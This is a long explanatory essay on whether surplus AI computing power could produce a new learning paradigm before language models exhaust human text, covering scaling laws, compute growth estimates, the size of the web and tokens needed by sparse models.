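# Could growth in computing bring a different AI paradigm before language models run short of data?

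## What is the claim, and what would count as a different paradigm?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting text that people have written. For years, developers have improved them by training them on more text and with more computation, known as compute. Compute has been growing several-fold a year, while the stock of human text grows by a few per cent. Developers who continue this way will eventually have more compute than they can use on the available text.

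People disagree about what happens then. One argument is that the surplus will make quite different ways of learning practical, and that one of them will take over before the text shortage stops language models from improving. In this debate, a language model's "paradigm" mostly means the way it gets its abilities, so judging the argument requires some knowledge of how that works.

### How a language model learns

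A developer first cuts text into tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in the text. The training program then computes how far the prediction was from the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make the true sequence more likely (Greene 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*).

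Surprisal measures the model's error on each token. It equals −log2(p), where p is the probability the model gave the true token, so a probability of a half gives one bit and an eighth gives three. The average surprisal over a text is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards training models to lower this loss as the source of the intelligence in modern AI, with the other methods mostly harnessing it.

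Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet follow instructions well. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes two further stages. The model first trains on the best available text and worked examples of reasoning. It then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. For many tasks the score comes from a verifier, a program that checks whether the code runs or the proof holds. The RL stage has become very large. Lambert gives the example of Beam, a model whose developer pretrained it on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 chips for another four weeks, with more than 100 million attempts.

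How much text does pretraining need? Researchers estimate this from a scaling law, a formula that they fit to the results of many training runs. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives the usual form, which goes back to a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because no one can fully predict what a writer will put next. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. The terms with N and D are the loss added by having too small a model and too little text, respectively.

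The total is the sum of the two penalties, so both have to shrink for it to keep falling. Suppose each stands at 0.2. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, quote a value of 0.34 for the exponent a from the Chinchilla study. With that value, making the model a hundred times larger cuts the model-size penalty to about 0.04, and the total falls from 0.4 to 0.24. A further hundredfold increase brings the total only to 0.21. No model, however large, gets the total below 0.2, because the text penalty stays at 0.2.

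As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Under the Chinchilla recipe, the lowest loss for a given compute budget comes from using roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so N and D should grow in proportion as the budget grows. A hundred times the compute therefore calls for a model ten times larger and ten times as much text.

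A larger model can therefore make up for having less text only up to a point. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on how much data AI systems need, finds that, starting from the best split between size and text, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of ten. At the best split the two penalties are about equal, so removing the model penalty lets the text penalty double for the same total loss. With b near 0.3, a doubled text penalty corresponds to 2^(1/0.3), or about ten times fewer tokens. The formula may even overstate the benefit of size, because it assumes that no token is repeated. When Kim and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens under a standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters ended up worse than one with 600 million.

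### Three ways to run short

"Limited by data" can mean several things. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates quantity, quality and coverage.

The formula describes a shortage of quantity, where the developer needs more text of a kind it already has, such as another Wikipedia. A shortage of quality means that too little of the text demonstrates a skill well. The web has a lot of mathematics, for example, but far fewer careful step-by-step solutions to hard problems. A shortage of coverage means that the data doesn't show a skill at all. Forethought gives the example of financial models in spreadsheets, where a developer may have many finished models but nothing that shows an expert building one.

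Extra compute helps with these to different degrees. It can stretch a limited quantity of text by letting a model train on the same text more than once. It can raise quality wherever a verifier exists, since the model can make a thousand attempts and keep the ones that pass. Missing coverage is harder to fix, because somebody has to record the skill or the system has to acquire it through its own practice. A developer could therefore be short of data for some kinds of work while trillions of unread tokens remain, so "before language models run short" does not refer to a single date.

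### The argument in five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Compute for AI keeps growing fast.
2. The stock of usable human text does not.
3. The resulting surplus of compute is worth most to learning methods that need little text.
4. Such methods exist, and researchers will find them in time.
5. These methods overtake language models before the shortage of text stops language models from improving.

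The first two depend on measurement and extrapolation. Kim and colleagues use annual growth factors of 4 for pretraining compute and 1.03 for web text. If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, four times the compute requires twice the text, so demand for text doubles each year while supply grows by 3%. But the shortage begins only when demand reaches the whole stock, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, expect to happen between 2026 and 2032.

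The third premise holds only if an unfamiliar method offers a better return than the other uses of surplus compute, at least to somebody with enough chips to try it. A developer could instead make more passes over the same text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), citing an earlier study, describes this as close to lossless for up to about four passes, after which the gains fade quickly. The developer could also run more RL, have models write training data, or serve more customers.

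The fourth premise contains two claims. The first is that a way of learning that needs less data is possible. This looks likely enough from the human case, since *The data black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model. The second is that researchers will find such a method within a few years, and the human case is little help in predicting when they will.

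The fifth premise is about which comes first, a new paradigm or the text shortage, and it puts some strain on the argument. The shortage is supposed to leave compute idle and make developers look for alternatives, but the conclusion requires it to come late enough for a new paradigm to arrive first. If developers start searching in earnest only after text runs out, they may well find a new paradigm, but the answer to the title question is still no. If the shortage never takes hold, a new paradigm has to overtake language models that are still improving. The argument works best if developers see the shortage coming and spend on alternatives before it arrives.

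### Three rival views

On the most pessimistic view, data runs short and AI progress slows before another paradigm is ready to take over. Villalobos and colleagues argue that public human text cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade, though they think synthetic data and more efficient learning might keep progress going. The later training stages may not escape the shortage either. According to *The data black hole*, each skill a developer wants takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes. If so, the scarce input becomes expert time, which does not grow fourfold a year.

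Others see no need for a shift, because developers can use compute to produce more data, or to make better use of the data they have, within the present paradigm. In RL, developers already spend compute on attempts, a verifier picks out the good ones, and these become training material. Pretraining can also make better use of data. By training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions, along with other changes, Kim and colleagues reached a loss that they estimate would take the standard recipe about five times more data. Their experiments were small, so the benefit at the scale of a leading model is an extrapolation. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The test text comes from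 OpenAI's own codebase, so the result bears more directly on code than on prose, but one would not expect it from a method that had run out of data.

The third rival view is that compute will be abundant but probably won't help much, because ideas are the scarce input. A new paradigm would then depend on an insight that may come next year or in thirty years. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI is back in an "age of research", "just with big computers". This view conflicts with the main argument over the words "in time" in the fourth premise. The two positions become similar if abundant compute lets researchers test many more ideas, but not if the hard part is thinking of the right experiment.

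### A test for a paradigm shift

Here a paradigm shift means a change after which predicting human text is no longer the main source of a leading system's abilities. One way to test for this is to remove the training stages in which a system learns to predict human text, give the freed compute to the remaining stages, and train again from random parameters. If most of the system's abilities survive, the shift has happened. Nobody will run this test at full scale just to settle a definition, but researchers can run it on small models, and for most designs the result is fairly easy to predict.

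To count as "leading", a system also has to match the best language models across a wide range of work. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind's researchers presented in 2017, learned to beat specialised game programs without studying human games. It passes the deletion test trivially, because it has no text stage to delete. But it played only board games, so it did not displace anything.

Today's reasoning models don't count as a different paradigm, because they still depend on pretraining. RL needs something to reward, and a model with random parameters produces gibberish that no verifier will pass. *The data black hole* states the general condition that a model must already give the correct solution some probability before RL can strengthen it. Transformer reports that most of what these models know still comes from pretraining.

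Other measures suggest that the shift may already have happened. Lambert finds that, on balance, RL now uses more compute than pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss, so OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training. Shares of compute and of recent progress are reasonable things to measure, but the deletion test is a better guide here because it shows what the system depends on. A system that cannot do without text prediction is still exposed to a shortage of text.

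Solving the data shortage would not necessarily count as a paradigm shift under this test. A model that learned everything by predicting human text, but needed only as much of it as a person does, would end the shortage and still fail the test. A system could also pass the test while reading a great deal, as people do, as long as most of its abilities came from something other than reading.

Changes to AI systems then fall into three degrees. The mildest is a better language model, which still learns by predicting human text but learns more from each token. The methods of Kim and colleagues belong here. Even a replacement for the transformer, the network design behind language models since 2017, would belong here, because a new design that trains on the same text would still run out of it. Forethought similarly counts inventions as big as the transformer among new techniques and mentions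 "an entire new paradigm" separately.

A larger step is to keep the same model but change its training signal. The base model is still trained on human text, but it then learns from scores on its outputs. RL with a verifier is the existing example.

The most radical change is a learner that does not start from human text. David Silver, who led DeepMind's RL research, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that plans to build one. Transformer describes the aim as using RL to produce a model's intelligence, rather than only to refine it as current practice does. Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs is working on systems that learn how the world behaves from images, sound and other observation. These world models need little text but may still need a lot of other data. According to Transformer, the ideal material for them is first-person video of ordinary tasks,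 which is harder to get than text, and start-ups are paying people to film themselves doing laundry. Only Silver's approach turns compute directly into experience, by letting a system practise in simulation.

The answer to the title question depends on the degree of change. Extra compute continues to help produce better language models, but these don't count as a paradigm shift under the definition used here. The new training signal has already arrived. Lambert dates "the RL era" to the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, three years before the median date that Villalobos and colleagues give for full use of the text stock. The question remains open only for a learner that doesn't start from human text. No such learner rivals the leading language models, and Ineffable Intelligence has no product yet.

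Much of the apparent disagreement comes from not saying how large a change would count as a new paradigm. Transformer reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing on the way to human-level AI at roughly 50 per cent. A big idea might be a way to make RL work without clear right answers, or a memory that keeps learning after release. Either could be added to a model first trained on internet text, so his estimate need not be a forecast of a new paradigm.

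## How fast is computing for AI growing, and how long can it last?

The argument's first premise is that compute for AI keeps growing fast. "Compute for AI" can mean the compute used in the largest single training run, a company's total compute, or what the company has left over for experiments. People often quote a growth rate for one of these as if it applied to the others. The size of a training run determines how much text a language model needs, while researchers who want to try another way of learning depend on compute for experiments.

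### The largest training runs

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that computing for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, grows four- to fivefold a year. This is the best-known growth rate, and it comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI. There is little data on closed models after early 2025, so later figures are mostly estimates by outsiders.

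In October 2026 the New York Times put the computing used to train GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, at nearly 10^27 FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released about three and a half years earlier, probably took around 2 × 10^25. That is a fiftyfold rise, equivalent to about tripling each year. If the computing had quadrupled each year, Astra would have needed roughly 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

The growth was uneven. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone to continue this pattern. But OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

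OpenAI had found a better use for the money. Until late 2024, developers typically put a hundred times more compute into pretraining than into the later stages of training. Epoch AI estimates that the RL methods behind reasoning models, which arrived around then, let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new training matches $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the older later-stage training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it would have needed to run more experiments and lacked the time and training material, while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was ahead on coding.

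Epoch AI expected the pause to be short because RL was growing fast enough to soon take up a large share of the whole training budget. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, which is consistent with the available estimates. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a possible figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, about a third of the figure for Astra.

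But the largest training runs have not always produced the best models. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

### What companies have, and what they use it for

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total computing capacity over time, measured in electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power roughly tripled each year, and compute grew about fourfold because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

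Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the 2025 figure into the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as a unit of computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The median estimates for the other large developers are 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI.

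Most of the evidence for 2026 is about spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Compute grows at a slightly different rate from spending because the price of computing power changes. Chips usually become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, but the price of renting them rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026 as companies competed for supply. Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

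Only part of a company's compute goes to research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or inference (running finished models for users). In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which included final training runs. Its projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. That is 1.8 times as much in dollars, and a little over twice as much compute if chips improved at the usual rate. Research compute therefore grew much more slowly than total compute.

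A year's research compute is still large compared with a training run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and Nesov assumes developers get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. More than nine-tenths of the year's research compute would have been left for experiments and smaller models.

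Epoch AI finds that customers' demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to meet it. Anyone who wants compute for an unfamiliar way of learning has to compete with paying customers and with colleagues who are improving language models.

### Could training runs keep growing until 2030?

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, as far beyond GPT-4 in scale as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. It estimated the largest run that each of four obstacles would permit.

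| Obstacle | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, linked sites across the US | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images, audio and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Present chips and networks | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

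Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and 27 megawatts of power capacity. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 chips would be four times more energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic would double their efficiency again, and training runs would last three times as long. Together these changes divide the power needed by 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times the power of the Llama run, or 6 gigawatts.

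The latency limit exists because training happens in sequence. A model must process one batch of text before the training program can adjust its parameters and start on the next, and signals take time to pass through the model's layers and between chips. Developers can put more text into each batch, but beyond a certain size this helps less and less. A large enough run would therefore take too long, however many chips it used.

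Two years later, construction looks ahead of what the study assumed. Epoch AI had guessed that the best-equipped American company might have about 8 gigawatts for a single training run in 2030. OpenAI forecasts internally that it will have "low double-digit" gigawatts in total during 2027, though it will need much of that to serve its users. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it more than triples each year. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and the world's stock tripled during that year.

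Training runs have lagged behind. They have grown about threefold a year since GPT-4, and would have to grow just under fourfold a year from Astra's estimated total to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by late 2030. A lack of hardware doesn't seem to be the reason. Nesov calculated that OpenAI's Abilene site would have enough chips in 2026 to pretrain a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, four times the estimate for Astra.

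### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

All of these comparisons depend on knowing how much compute the leading models took, and outsiders seem to have been guessing too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stated that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. The figure includes RL, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Anthropic had said earlier that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a blog note by Willison (2025).

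The disclosure does not contradict the estimate for Astra, because The New York Times was estimating OpenAI's strongest model and Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov notes that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have used more than 10^26. But the estimate for Astra could be off by a factor of two, as Nesov's own estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models may have been. He had put their initial training at roughly the work of 50,000 H100s and now thinks 25,000 more likely.

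Claims about how near the limits are usually start from the training compute of today's best models. If that is 10^26 FLOP rather than 10^27, the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible for 2030 is 2,000 times as much, rather than 200 times. Developers would then have to grow their training runs almost sevenfold a year to reach that level by late 2030. If they grew them fourfold a year, they would reach it about 20 months later than if they had started from 10^27.

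A text shortage would also come about 20 months later with training runs of 10^26 FLOP than with runs of 10^27. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smaller run needs about 18 trillion tokens and the larger about 58 trillion, and the need for text doubles each year when compute quadruples. Developers who overtrain their models need more text for the same compute. The delay disappears if the few largest models, for which Kaplan gave no figure, reach the limits first.

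The disclosure both weakens and strengthens the argument about a new paradigm. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, so Claude's improvement is poor evidence for what ever larger training runs can do. But the surplus of compute now looks bigger. At 40 per cent utilisation, Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed 10^26 operations in about two and a half days. Companies evidently acquired far more compute than a single training run could use without first running out of text. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests that much of it goes to experiments.

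### Why growth may slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic's computing power has been growing faster than the world's total, and that can't last indefinitely. Together they had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share reaches about 80 per cent within five years, after which their compute can grow little faster than the world total. To keep up fourfold growth at that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

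Growth could also slow because larger projects take longer to build. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimates how the lead time between planning a new model and releasing it grows with investment. A company can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, the company may also need a new power plant, which takes two to three years. At $300 billion, the industry would have to build new chip factories, each of which takes four to five years. Overall, each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time.

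Longer lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They fund one step, wait to see whether the resulting product earns money, and then decide on the next. Epoch AI estimates that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend implies.

Epoch AI expected this slowdown soon, but it had not come by late 2026. The essay estimated from OpenAI's spending that its compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, and that spending has since been rising about threefold a year. Builders can also work faster than usual, as xAI (now SpaceXAI) did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, so the companies are only now reaching the spending levels at which Epoch AI expects the longest waits. The argument also applies more to a company's total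 compute than to its training runs. Developers can keep training runs growing for another year or two by giving them a larger share of the total, though that leaves less for experiments.

Nesov bases his projection on the cost of training systems. From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of a leading system grew about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Computing power per dollar grew about 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending accounted for most of the rest. A system for 2026 costs $22 billion to $28 billion. On the same path, one for 2028 would cost $140 billion, which Nesov finds borderline plausible. One for 2030 would cost $770 billion, which he finds implausible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

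Once spending stops rising, compute will grow by a factor of only 1.4 a year. The compute of training systems might grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but at the slower rate another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Nesov also expects natural text to run out at around the time spending levels off.

One reader objected that the calculation leaves out supply-side responses, such as chip makers cutting their profit margins when demand weakens. The reader assumed that factories produce 1.3 times as much chip area each year and that each unit of area becomes 1.2 times as capable, which gives growth of about 1.55 times a year. Nesov revised his estimate to a similar figure by assuming that spending rises 10 per cent a year, and brought the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. Another reader worried that growth could fall below 1.4 times a year, because chip makers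 pay for research out of sales, and chips may stop improving if sales stop growing. These differences are small compared with the drop from 3.55 times a year, which the critics accept would follow if spending stalled.

Growth in computing for AI has not stalled yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That could be the start of the commercial success that Nesov allows for, but AI companies would need several times as much revenue to pay for training systems that cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

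### Limits by agreement or by law

Companies and governments could also slow growth on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines possible legislation to pace frontier development, with speed limits to stop AI systems from improving themselves in a fully automated loop. He reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as intended. A six-week delay has only a slight effect on compute, because training runs that grow fourfold a year grow by a factor of about 1.2 in that time.

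A cap on training compute could be a lasting limit, but Kaplan's disclosure makes such a cap harder to enforce. As backslashN argues, if leading models need no more than 10^26 FLOP, inspectors who watch only the largest clusters could miss a dangerous project. Nesov replies that whether they would miss it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that a model as strong as Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 FLOP even with the methods that became available in 2026.

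Pachocki proposed a limit on pretraining loss instead. Developers would adopt common thresholds and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Because the limit is on loss rather than compute, better algorithms could bring a developer to the threshold on a fixed compute budget. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan worries developers held back in pretraining would turn to more RL. By the same logic, they might put some of the compute into learning methods that don't start from text.

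A broader pause would have the opposite effect. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests beginning with a temporary halt to improvements in frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. A government might enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Companies could keep adding chips under that rule, but their researchers could not use them to look for a different way of learning.

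## When would language models run out of human text?

With the need for text doubling each year, the date of a shortage depends on how much usable text people have put online and how many tokens developers use per parameter. The best-known estimate of the stock of text comes from Villalobos and colleagues, who published it in 2022 and revised it in 2024. Their forecast is now old enough to compare with how much text developers report using.

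### Counting the public web

Nobody has a list of all web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index. They chose 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word occurs on 1 per cent of pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, but estimates varied widely from word to word, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

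Judging by Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, the average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about four bytes. Combining the central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

The researchers also estimated the supply of text from how much people write. They put the amount internet users uploaded in 2024 at between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens, and the total over the years at about 3,100 trillion. The total includes text on closed platforms that search engines can't reach, so they treat it as an upper bound.

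Villalobos and colleagues concluded from two studies of filtering that developers could train on 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. They also allowed for repeated passes over the same text. An earlier study had found that repetition could increase a dataset's effective size by a factor of 3 to 15, but they capped the factor at 5 because going higher would take many inefficient passes.

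Epoch AI, which did the study, puts the result at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper's figure is nearer 400 trillion, but the difference is small compared with that interval. The 300 trillion already allows for repetition, so multiplying it by another four or five passes would count repetition twice. The number of distinct tokens is much lower, perhaps 60 trillion to 100 trillion if repetition accounts for a factor of three to five.

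To forecast when models would use all of this text, the researchers averaged two projections of demand. One extended the historical growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other started from projected compute and assumed 20 tokens per parameter. The median forecast for full use was 2028, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032.

The 2022 version was far more pessimistic, putting the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicting that developers would use it up by 2024, according to Epoch AI, or by 2026, according to Fortune (2024). Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and developers kept training models. The first estimate had assumed that about half of all good text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which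 raised the estimate fivefold, and allowing for repetition raised it by another factor of two to five. The web hardly changed in those two years, but developers learned to use more of it and may do so again.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the older figure of about 10 trillion tokens for high-quality public text. It describes training sets as approaching that limit, although several developers report using three times as much. "High-quality" has no agreed definition, so two estimates of the stock can differ thirtyfold without either containing an arithmetic error.

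### What developers report using

The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens when Villalobos and colleagues made their forecast. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have brought them to about 58 trillion in 2026, but the published figures are lower. In 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and Meta reported 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 25 trillion, and DeepSeek reported more than 32 trillion that year for each of its V4 models.

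The figures behind this apparent plateau exclude the companies with the most compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish token counts for their leading models, which may well have trained on more. A developer can also report a flat count because it has become more selective about its data. Still, no published training run has come near 300 trillion tokens.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes in unusual detail where the model's text came from. Microsoft's crawler collected 1.2 trillion pages. Removing banned and unsuitable sites left 794 billion, removing exact copies left 423 billion, and removing near-copies left about 190 billion. Common Crawl added 24 billion. The total of about 214 billion is fairly close to the 250 billion pages that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for Google's index from search results, although that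 index probably still contains many near-copies.

Microsoft was much stricter about quality than their estimate assumes. It kept 4.6 billion of the 73 billion English pages from its own crawl for general use, or about 6 per cent, though separate searches recovered more pages on science and programming. The low share doesn't prove that the rest was worthless, since Microsoft had no need of it. The main training run used 30 trillion tokens, drawn from a collection of 29.2 trillion distinct ones, and it was very uneven:

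| Type of text | Distinct tokens (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 1.65 |
| PDFs from the web | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| General web text | 8.1 | 0.55 |
| Other languages | 8.1 | 0.06 |

Microsoft trained on its mathematics text more than five times and left almost half of its general web text unused. It had used up the repetition allowance for mathematics while its total token count was still far from the limit. A single date for running out of text hides this difference between subjects. Developers will exhaust the best mathematics text years before they exhaust ordinary web pages, and some have already exhausted the mathematics.

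### Working out a date

The forecast can be recalculated with the rules of thumb from earlier sections. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute rule of 6 × N × D becomes 0.3 × D², where D is the number of tokens. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, would therefore use the 58 trillion tokens already mentioned. A run that used the whole stock of 300 trillion tokens would take 0.3 × (3 × 10^14)², or 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 27 times the estimate for Astra. If training compute grew fourfold a year from late 2026, runs would reach that size in a little over two years, so the stock would last until early 2029.

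If training compute tripled each year, as it has on average for OpenAI's training runs since GPT-4, the supply of human text would last about three years. The starting point matters more than the growth rate. Starting from 10^26 FLOP instead adds the 20 months worked out earlier, which moves the date to late 2030 if compute grows fourfold a year.

Overtraining makes the text run out sooner. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the recipe recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers. With five times the recommended tokens per parameter, a run of 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, reached a little over one year after Astra, needs the full 300 trillion tokens. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained at about ten times the recommended ratio. Epoch AI calculated that overtraining the largest models a hundredfold would have used up the stock by 2025, but developers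 usually save such extreme ratios for small models because overtraining a very large one costs too much.

Uncertainty about the stock of text has only a modest effect on the date when models would run out. Because the need for text doubles each year, twice as much usable text would delay that date by a year, and half as much would bring it forward by a year. The tenfold range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens therefore shifts the date by a little over three years.

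### Why sparse models may need more text

The 20-token rule comes from dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many leading models are now sparse, a design also called a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, or experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. Microsoft's model has 512 experts in each such layer and uses 8 per token, so about 35 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters are active for each token. Only active parameters count towards N in the compute formula.

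Developers like sparse models because they reach a given loss with less compute, but these models need more text to do it. One explanation is that each expert trains on only a fraction of the tokens. When a model uses 8 of its 512 experts for each token, the average expert receives one token in 64.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov combines two measurements to estimate how much more data sparse models need. In experiments published in January 2025, a model with one-eighth of its parameters active did best with about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and a model with one thirty-second active did best with about six times as many. Meta had found that a large dense model trained on Meta's own data did best with 40 tokens per parameter, rather than 20. Multiplying 40 by three and by six gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

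This has some support from Microsoft, which treats 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter as close to compute-optimal for its sparse designs. The table applies the different ratios to the stock of 300 trillion tokens, assuming compute grows fourfold a year.

| Tokens per active parameter | Text needed at 10^27 FLOP (trillions) | Compute at which 300 trillion are needed (FLOP) | Years away, starting from 10^27 | Years away, starting from 10^26 |
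|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (dense) | 58 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 100 (dense, overtrained fivefold) | 129 | 5.4 × 10^27 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 120 (one-eighth active) | 141 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 240 (one thirty-second active) | 200 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

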